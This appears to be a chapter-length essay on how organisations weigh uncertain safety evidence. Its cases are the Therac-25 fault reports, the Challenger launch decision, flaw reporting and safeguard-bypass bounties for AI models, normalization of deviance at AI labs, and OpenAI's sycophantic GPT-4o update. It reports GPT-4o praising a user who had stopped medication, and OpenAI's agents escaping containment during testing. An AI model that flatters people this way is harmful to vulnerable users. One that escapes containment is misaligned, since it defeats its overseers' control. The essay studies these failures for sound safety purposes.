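Hager's reproduction had more effect than any of the earlier reports because it didn't depend on AECL finding him credible. The company's engineers could follow his steps on their own machine and see the result, and so could other users. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses on his Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students started using it. He experimented with the students' odd ways of editing and traced the trouble to the same software error. For years the error had seemed to be only a nuisance on the Therac-20, because the machine's interlocks kept the beam off when it could have killed someone.

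Reproducing one fault did not reveal the next one. In September 1986 AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its planned corrections "virtually eliminated" the possibility of lethal doses like those at Tyler. Less than four months later, a different fault, in the counter, caused the second Yakima overdose. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but AECL had not yet installed them.

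Users had meanwhile begun to compare cases. At their first meeting, in 1986, they complained that AECL gave them incomplete information, and its representative answered that the company did not wish to spread rumors. The clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock. AECL called it redundant, but the other users disagreed. In March 1987 the users met again with AECL and the American and Canadian regulators. They reviewed all six accidents and drew up a prioritized list of changes. Gordon Symonds, a Canadian regulator, recalled that the parties reached a consensus in one day.

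AECL might have ignored the list if the FDA had not been able to compel it to act. In May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan. It also made AECL write to its customers again, because the letter about the cursor key described neither the defect nor the danger. The FDA sent the plan back several times for lack of detail. After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, as Leveson and Turner recount. The fifth and final version of the plan, in July 1987, included a circuit that cut off the beam after one dangerous pulse, whatever the software did, and the independent turntable device that a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985.

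The FDA got involved late partly because the law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. It first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department, and apparently learned of Marietta only after that. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

There was never an official investigation of the accidents, so much remains unknown. Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of how AECL managed or checked its software. The programmer left the company in 1986, and the lawsuit in which lawyers hoped to question him was settled before they could. No one has established which errors caused the first three overdoses, although an FDA official thought the counter probably caused the one in Hamilton. Without records of AECL's internal discussions, we can't tell whether anyone there suspected the software and kept quiet. There is also no count of the complaints that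 AECL rightly dismissed.

### Reporting faults in AI models

Outsiders also find many of the faults in AI models, and the developers face AECL's problem of deciding which reports to believe. Evaluators hired by a lab have a contact there, but independent researchers often don't know where to send a report. In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors, proposed a shared system for reporting flaws, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A researcher would fill in a standard form that identifies the model, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it.

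If the flaw is in the model's answers, the form should also state how often the bad answer appears, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a bad answer appears 2% of the time, a developer who tries the prompt 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it. Knowing the rate lets the developer work out how many times to try.

Under the proposal, companies would also promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, a protection known as a safe harbor. A central body would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. AECL received reports about all of its machines, but an AI developer doesn't normally see what researchers send to its competitors, even though a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

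A year later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or the product through which the reporter had used it, although developers said they needed these details. Many researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and there was little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors. Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" the equivalent for ordinary software. They had a reason to stress the defects because they were presenting a replacement, but the differences between the forms are easy to check.

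Their replacement, FLARE-AI, produces one report that a researcher can send to many developers and databases at once. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release in July, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. There is no evidence yet that it gets flaws fixed sooner.

Labs have done more to accept reports than to pool them. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it. In March, OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of safety problems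 that don't count as security vulnerabilities, a change the 2025 paper had proposed. In July, OpenAI also made its bounty for defeating its biological safeguards permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but that program is private.

OpenAI's general safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that are "consistently reproducible", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for a security flaw. Requiring reproducibility is reasonable when money is at stake because it discourages guesses, but it would have excluded the first report from Tyler. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* objects that developers in these programs grade the reports themselves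 by criteria they don't explain, often after making the researcher sign a broad confidentiality agreement. Such agreements could keep researchers from comparing cases as the Therac-25's users did.

Developers receive too many reports to give each one the attention that Hager gave to Malfunction 54. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, writes that technology companies complain that poorly researched reports written with AI make the genuine ones hard to find. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Precise steps help, because a developer can run them automatically and see whether the fault appears. Reports that can't be reproduced this way are harder to handle, since most are probably worthless but a few may describe a fault that appears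 one time in 256. Leveson and Turner recommend that every company building hazardous equipment log and track reported hazards. For an AI developer, that would mean keeping the reports it can't reproduce and checking each new report against them.

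## Judging a hazard from incomplete data: the Challenger launch

Engineers at NASA found the fault in the shuttle years before it killed anyone, whereas AECL's engineers couldn't find the fault in their machine. The disagreement at NASA was over how dangerous the fault was. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. Thiokol's executives reversed the recommendation that night. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died. Most of the evidence about the decision comes from the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Former Secretary of State William Rogers led the commission.

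### The joint and the cold

Each booster consisted of steel segments that workers stacked at the launch site. The bottom rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the top of the one below, and two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around this "field joint" to keep burning gas inside. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the primary O-ring into the gap between the metal surfaces. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

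The same pressure bent the metal, widening the gap at the primary ring by as much as 0.029 inches within about six-tenths of a second. An O-ring had to seal before the gap opened or spring out fast enough to follow the metal. Cold rubber is stiff and regains its shape slowly. Thiokol measured this in 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between two plates, then moving the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The test left out the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place, so it could not show at what temperature a real joint would leak.

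No earlier shuttle had launched with its joints colder than 53°F. When Challenger took off, the air was at 36°F, and the Commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed was at 28°F, give or take 5 degrees. Thiokol later calculated that it was at 16°F, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (1986). In tests after the accident, O-rings squeezed as tightly as those in the failed joint did not seal at 25°F, and they did not seal consistently without leaking gas until the temperature reached 55°F.

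### Four years of damaged seals

Thiokol's designers had expected pressure to close the joint, but in a 1977 test it opened instead. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for a branch chief to sign. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

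The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After its second flight, that November, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches, although neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They changed the joint's rating from "Criticality 1R", where the R meant it had a backup, to "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983. Several managers still believed that the backup would work except in the worst cases, and some documents continued to list the joint as 1R.

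In February 1984 a flight came back with two eroded primary rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory. Based on that 0.005-inch margin, managers approved the next launch and accepted that some erosion might occur. In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, and soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, a leak that engineers called blow-by. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made blow-by more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight. It described the condition as "not desirable but is acceptable".

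The 0.090-inch limit lasted until that April, when a primary ring in another kind of joint, at the rocket's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The secondary ring held but was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the limit applied only to rings that had sealed. He blamed a weak leak test, which could miss a bad ring because the putty held the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too.

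In July 1985 Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which meant that each flight needed either a fix or a reason to believe the problem wouldn't recur. He then waived it for every flight, six in a row before Challenger's. Mulloy understood the constraint as a requirement to present the latest damage at each review and show it was within past experience, though anyone who had seen only the word "constraint" might have expected it to stop a launch.

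NASA placed contractors at management Level IV, project managers such as Mulloy at Level III, the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Level II, and the head of spaceflight, Jesse Moore, at Level I. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to Level II, but according to the Rogers Commission, neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint, the reason for it or its waivers. The paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews was several inches thick and did not mention the O-rings. Higher management had some warning, however. Levels I and II had approved the 1983 waiver, and an August 1985 briefing at headquarters called the lack of a good backup seal in the field joint "most critical", but also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Aldrich and Moore had not heard that cold made the problem worse.

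### The teleconference

Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of the forecast on the afternoon of January 27. After a first call with NASA at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. Lovingood's superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, who was also Mulloy's boss, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

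The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said that sealing with a cold O-ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He pointed to the soot from the 53°F flight. Somebody replied that an October 1985 flight at 75°F had also had blow-by (hot gas leaking past a seal), and Boisjoly answered that the cold flight's soot was much worse. In the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, he recalls that people asked him several times to quantify his concerns. He said that he couldn't and that he had been trying to get more data since October, and told the group only that the cold was "away from goodness".

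Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. That flight had come back with the worst blow-by in a field joint, so 53°F was a poor dividing line between safe and unsafe temperatures. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, wanted a delay, but even he testified that he could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit. He could not see why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which the booster had qualified.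 Mulloy thought the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was then 55°F.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, its senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went to the front of the table to make their case with a sketch and photographs, but gave up when the managers didn't respond. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Then the four executives, including Lund, voted to launch. When the call resumed, Thiokol said its data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was so upset that he later didn't remember the question.

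Half an hour later Mulloy phoned Aldrich to say that bad weather might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered them a Level III matter that his level had resolved. At 5 a.m. Reinartz and Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that everyone had agreed there was no problem. Lucas later testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch.

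Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that night "the roles kind of switched", and his team tried to prove that the boosters would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that they could not have proved that every field joint would fail, because five of Challenger's six did not.

### What the flight record showed

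The engineers had temperature data from earlier flights. The Rogers Commission printed two charts, one showing only the flights with damaged field-joint O-rings and another showing every flight. The first chart shows little sign that cold mattered. Seven flights had damage, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings, with three, but the warmest had the next most, with two. The second chart adds the sixteen flights without damage, which were all at 66°F or above.

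| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because someone who groups flights after seeing the damage can choose the most striking grouping.

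Accounts differ on whether the first chart misled anyone that night. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley write in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989; introduction reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*) that these data played an important role in the teleconference. Simonoff writes in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1999) that two Thiokol employees made a table of damaged flights afterward to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts the engineers actually faxed were even less informative.

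Someone looking at all the joints together could also reasonably have blamed the leak test, instead of the cold, for the O-ring damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks, and in 1984 they raised the pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The air could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas reach the rings. Field joints were damaged on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of those that followed. Nozzle joints had even more damage, much of it on warm days.

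A logistic regression can separate the two. It estimates how the probability of an event changes with one or more measurements, and it keeps the answer between 0 and 1. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written for NASA after the accident, fitted one to the erosion of primary rings in field joints and found a clear effect of temperature but none of test pressure. With the leak test at 200 pounds per square inch, its equation is

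ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*T*,

where *p* is the chance of erosion in one joint and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. That gives about 3% at 70°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F, the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch.

For erosion to destroy a shuttle, gas must get past the eroded ring, which had happened in 7 of 24 cases across both kinds of joint, and then erode the secondary ring, which had happened in 2 of 7. Multiplying the 0.95 chance of erosion by these two fractions gives each joint about an 8% chance of an eroded secondary ring. The secondary ring must then fail, and nobody had data on how likely that was because no eroded secondary ring had failed. If 25% of them would fail, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is 11%. If 50% would, which would fit a 1985 memo in which Boisjoly called the outcome a "jump ball", that chance is about 22%.

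Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. By the earlier rule for delay, waiting for a 60°F day was worthwhile unless the delay did more than about 11% as much harm as losing a shuttle and its crew.

These estimates are rough. The launch was 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, and the National Academies' 90% interval for the chance of erosion runs from about 50% to 100%. Even with the last step fixed at 25%, the interval for losing a joint is 1% to 12%. Simonoff's equation for all 23 flights gives an 82% chance of damage to an O-ring at 31°F, but the figure rises to 96% when he leaves out one warm flight, in October 1985, which had blow-by at 75°F. All these statisticians also knew how the launch had ended, though Thiokol had identified cold as a factor a year before the launch.

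### A thousandfold disagreement

Feynman found a similar gap across the whole shuttle program. In his appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

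The 24 flights before Challenger's last could not settle whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate of the risk was right. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' after those flights. The National Academies put the historical failure rate of mature solid rockets at 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for a vehicle with two of them. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 25, NASA had a 38% chance of 24 straight successes.

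Feynman also attacked NASA's claim of a safety factor of three for a ring that had eroded a third of the way through its radius. The designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all, so Feynman took the erosion as a sign that they did not understand the joint, and was little reassured by how much of the ring remained.

### Four accounts of the decision

The Rogers Commission called the launch decision flawed and put much of the blame on failed communication. It thought it "highly unlikely" that the people who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. This account fits Aldrich and Moore well. Aldrich described to the Commission five failures of communication or organization, four of which involved NASA's safety program, including its absence from critical discussions. But Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy had heard the engineers' case, and Thiokol's executives were in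 the same room as the engineers. With better communication, Marshall might have learned that the engineers still objected after the vote, but poor communication does not explain why managers who had heard the warning found it unconvincing. The House committee that reviewed the Commission's work thought that years of poor technical decisions mattered more than poor communication.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers in those years followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each time damage appeared, engineers and managers analyzed it, found a reason to consider it acceptable, recorded the reason and flew again. After that, only worse damage would cause alarm. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as redefining the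 deviant as normal, step by step, and notes that Vaughan saw it again in the foam strikes before the loss of Columbia.

Two other conditions made this possible. The first, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy, is that the division of labor and the chain of command keep information from people even when nobody is hiding it. Each readiness review condensed the one below it, and managers at Level III had no reason to report a problem to Level II once they considered it resolved. The second, the "culture of production," was the shared assumption that schedules and budgets were an ordinary part of good engineering, so people did not experience them as pressure to take risks.

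Vaughan's account explains how competent people came to tolerate 0.053 inches of erosion, and later 0.171, but it explains the final night less completely. NASA had never launched at 31°F, so nobody had grown used to it, and Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold was outside their experience. Vaughan answers that the same culture determined what counted as an argument. NASA expected engineers to support a position with numbers, and Boisjoly's photographs looked weak beside the tests on which managers had based earlier approvals. That is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, since a culture could explain either outcome.

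In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argues that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but that their charts failed to show the evidence for it. None of the charts showed both temperature and damage for all the flights. Tufte drew one that did, with the forecast temperature far to the left of every earlier launch, and argued that such a chart would have made the danger plain. Simonoff agrees that a plot of all the flights would have raised alarms.

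Boisjoly and his co-authors answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002). They argue that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart that night because they did not have the temperatures for all the flights. They also accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and of misunderstanding the engineers' argument, which was about whether a cold ring could seal in time rather than about total damage. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his 1986 testimony supports two parts of the reply: he had told the teleconference that he lacked data he had been seeking for months, and he had argued mainly from the timing of the seal.

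Tufte is right that the flights without damage were informative and that the engineers made little use of them in their presentation. A better chart might have persuaded Hardy, though he would not have launched over Thiokol's objection in any case. But even if the engineers had used the later regression to tell NASA that the chance of disaster was about 13%, the launch would still have been likely to succeed, and managers who wanted proof that it was unsafe would not have had it. Under the usual rule, Thiokol had to show that it was safe to fly, so inconclusive data should have stopped the launch. In its final recommendation, Thiokol instead treated the inconclusive data as a reason to go ahead.

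### Testing the effect of near misses

Vaughan studied one organization after a disaster. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of the mechanism experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, as when a primary ring fails and the secondary ring holds.

Dillon and Tinsley first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it succeeded only through luck, a near miss. People rated the manager who had the near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded without luck, and rated both above the one whose mission failed.

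In a second set of experiments, people operated a simulated Mars rover. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe one version in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). Players learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

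Learning from survival can be reasonable when nobody knows the risk. Each storm that does no damage, for example, is some evidence that storms are mild. But the players had been told the risk, and Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information felt safer even when they did not lower their estimate of the probability of failure. This suggests that Thiokol and Marshall might have found a correct calculation less persuasive than four years of shuttles returning safely.

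The experiments support the psychological step in Vaughan's theory, that people feel safer after escaping harm. They do not test structural secrecy or the repeated written approvals, and the players were not risking a crew's lives or their own careers. The effect was also not universal at Thiokol, where Boisjoly saw the same near misses as his managers and became more worried.

### Normalization of deviance at AI labs

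In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are drifting in the same way. They compare these developers with the organizations behind Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and identify four shared causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the weakening of independent oversight. They argue that labs can follow every safety procedure and still fail, because the drift happens through the procedures themselves, as it did in NASA's reviews.

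The three accidents are well documented, but Barkett and colleagues say these cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review makes it more plausible that labs are susceptible, but it is not evidence about any lab.

The evidence on the labs themselves is mixed. OpenAI has confirmed in a report that its AI agents escaped containment during testing in July 2026. Safety researchers including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo have left OpenAI and publicly criticized its priorities. Labs also write their own safety frameworks, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean. These are signs of risk, dissent or weak outside oversight, but for normalization, a lab would have to notice a departure from its own standard, accept it because nothing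 bad had followed, and then treat it as the new standard. The O-ring records show each of these steps, but the paper cites no comparable series of decisions at a lab. An AI agent's escape would fit the pattern if the lab had recorded smaller escapes earlier and decided that they were tolerable.

Some of the comparisons have even less evidence behind them. Barkett and colleagues assert that the burden of proof at AI labs has shifted just as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any of today's models existed. Those works can explain why a race might put the burden on people who urge caution, but they can't show what happened at a release meeting. OpenAI's executives told the two employees who complained about monitoring that tests had to move quickly to keep the release on schedule. That answer is better evidence of production pressure,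 though it is a single exchange.

The paper acknowledges much of this, describing its contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical" and conceding that the departures and the revisions of safety frameworks are also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. It adds that AI labs know far more about this kind of failure than NASA did, and that flaws in a model are harder to measure than erosion in a ring. An engineer could measure an O-ring and find that 0.171 is more than 0.090. Labs often have no such number, and without a standard it is hard to say whether anyone has departed from one.

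To test whether labs are learning or normalizing deviance, Barkett and colleagues propose collecting every version of the labs' safety frameworks and coding each change as stricter or looser. If labs are learning, changes should follow new safety findings, and if they are normalizing deviance, the rules should loosen after moves by competitors. The two explanations may be hard to separate, because a rival's new model often brings new safety findings, and a looser rule may be right if the first one was too cautious. It would help to record the lab's stated reason for each change and whether it had set the old limit before or after seeing the result.

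The reported cuts in OpenAI's testing time could be a first case to examine. They look like normalization if each short test made the next one seem sufficient because nothing had gone wrong, or like learning if automated tests now find in days what used to take months. OpenAI could show which it is by rerunning a long evaluation on a model that had passed a short one.

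## Weighing testers' unease against good metrics: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before the Challenger launch, managers wanted numbers from engineers who had mostly photographs and judgment. OpenAI had plenty of numbers in April 2025, when it was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Nearly all of them looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy.

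### Why the update flattered people

OpenAI shapes a model's behavior partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI chooses how to weight them. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But people also like answers that agree with them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, relays researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do.

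A small change in how reward signals are weighted can change which answer training favors. Suppose the older signals give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings have 30% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described a similar effect. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

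### The evidence and the decision

Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in A/B tests with users, people preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The automated evaluations of behavior also looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.

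Accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers used the word among themselves but the decision-makers heard only that the tone was off. In that case, the most useful word in the warning never reached them. If they did know about the channel, OpenAI's account leaves out something important.

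OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. Complaints began at once. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

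That version, from late March, was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Most of these cases can't be blamed on the April update, which was live for only a few days, but they show that sycophancy was more than an annoyance.

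OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) mostly to track progress, and they had not blocked launches. OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

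### What a reasonable decider could have inferred

Lambert is fairly sympathetic to the decision-makers. He estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check, and notes that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. Suppose one update in twenty has a serious behavioral fault, and testers describe 60% of the faulty updates as slightly off, but also 30% of the sound ones. Hearing "slightly off" then raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to only about 10%, which a decision-maker could reasonably consider too low to justify canceling an update.

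The favorable user trial, however, gave little reason to lower that figure. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to win users' approval, and then took users' approval as evidence that the model was good. Both a flattering model and a better one would do well in such a trial. If they are equally likely to pass, a pass doesn't change the chance that the model has this fault. The decision-makers could have seen this at the time, because they knew about the new reward signal and OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy in its models.

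OpenAI could have waited a few days and run another test while people went on using the March version, though it framed the choice as launching the update or withholding it. If the test caught 80% of serious faults and OpenAI then fixed them, waiting would have about an 8% chance of preventing the harm. By the earlier rule, waiting is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 8% of the damage from a bad launch. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have lost little by waiting a few days. The testers' remark was a good enough reason to look for a fault before launching, though too weak to justify abandoning the update.

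### The pull of numbers

Lambert thinks that trusting the measurable over a gut feeling is central to how AI researchers work. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) found a similar tendency, which they call quantification fixation, in the general public. They ran 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 participants. People chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly varied which respect appeared as a number and which in words or pictures.

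In one experiment, participants chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. When they saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, 51.6% chose the five-star hotel. When they saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, 33.0% did.

In another experiment, both kinds of information had the same format. Participants decided which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance through the ranks and the other more likely to stay at the company. The instructions explained what each verbal description meant as a percentage, such as 95% for "almost certain".

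| Information given as numbers | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both qualities | 27.9% |
| Neither quality | 32.7% |
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |

The effect persisted when participants' own money was at stake. Chang and colleagues think it arises partly because numbers are easier to compare, and it disappeared in an experiment that replaced easy scores such as 75/100 with awkward ones such as 51/68. Actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference, but people who felt comfortable with numbers, as many employees of an AI lab presumably do, were more susceptible.

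The experiments only partly fit OpenAI's decision. Chang and colleagues gave participants equivalent information in both formats, so any shift in their choices was a distortion, whereas OpenAI's trial results and its testers' impressions contained different information. A measurement from many users can deserve more weight than a vague remark, and the experiments don't show whether OpenAI gave it too much. The participants were also individuals choosing in a few minutes, not a company with several teams and a review process. Still, choices barely differed between the all-numbers and all-words versions, which suggests that a lab should put the evidence for and against a launch in the same format where it can. For example, "Four of our five testers preferred the old version" is easier to compare with a trial result than "it feels off".

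### How to write up a qualitative concern

A decider can't do much with "slightly off". A usable report would give examples, with the exact prompts and the answers of the old and new versions side by side. It would predict a failure, including whom it would hurt. And it would propose a quick test and say in advance which result would settle the matter. A tester of the April update might have written:

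> The new version endorses bad plans. In 9 of 30 conversations, it praised an idea that the current version questioned. I expect it to encourage some people who are ill to stop treatment. Please run both versions on 200 prompts like these. If the new one endorses at least twice as many bad plans, we should hold the update. If the rates are about the same, I'll withdraw this objection.

The figures are made up, but the test was feasible. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. If the old version endorsed 20 of the 200 bad plans and the new version endorsed 60, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million. If the new version endorsed 22, the tester would have little reason to keep objecting on this ground.

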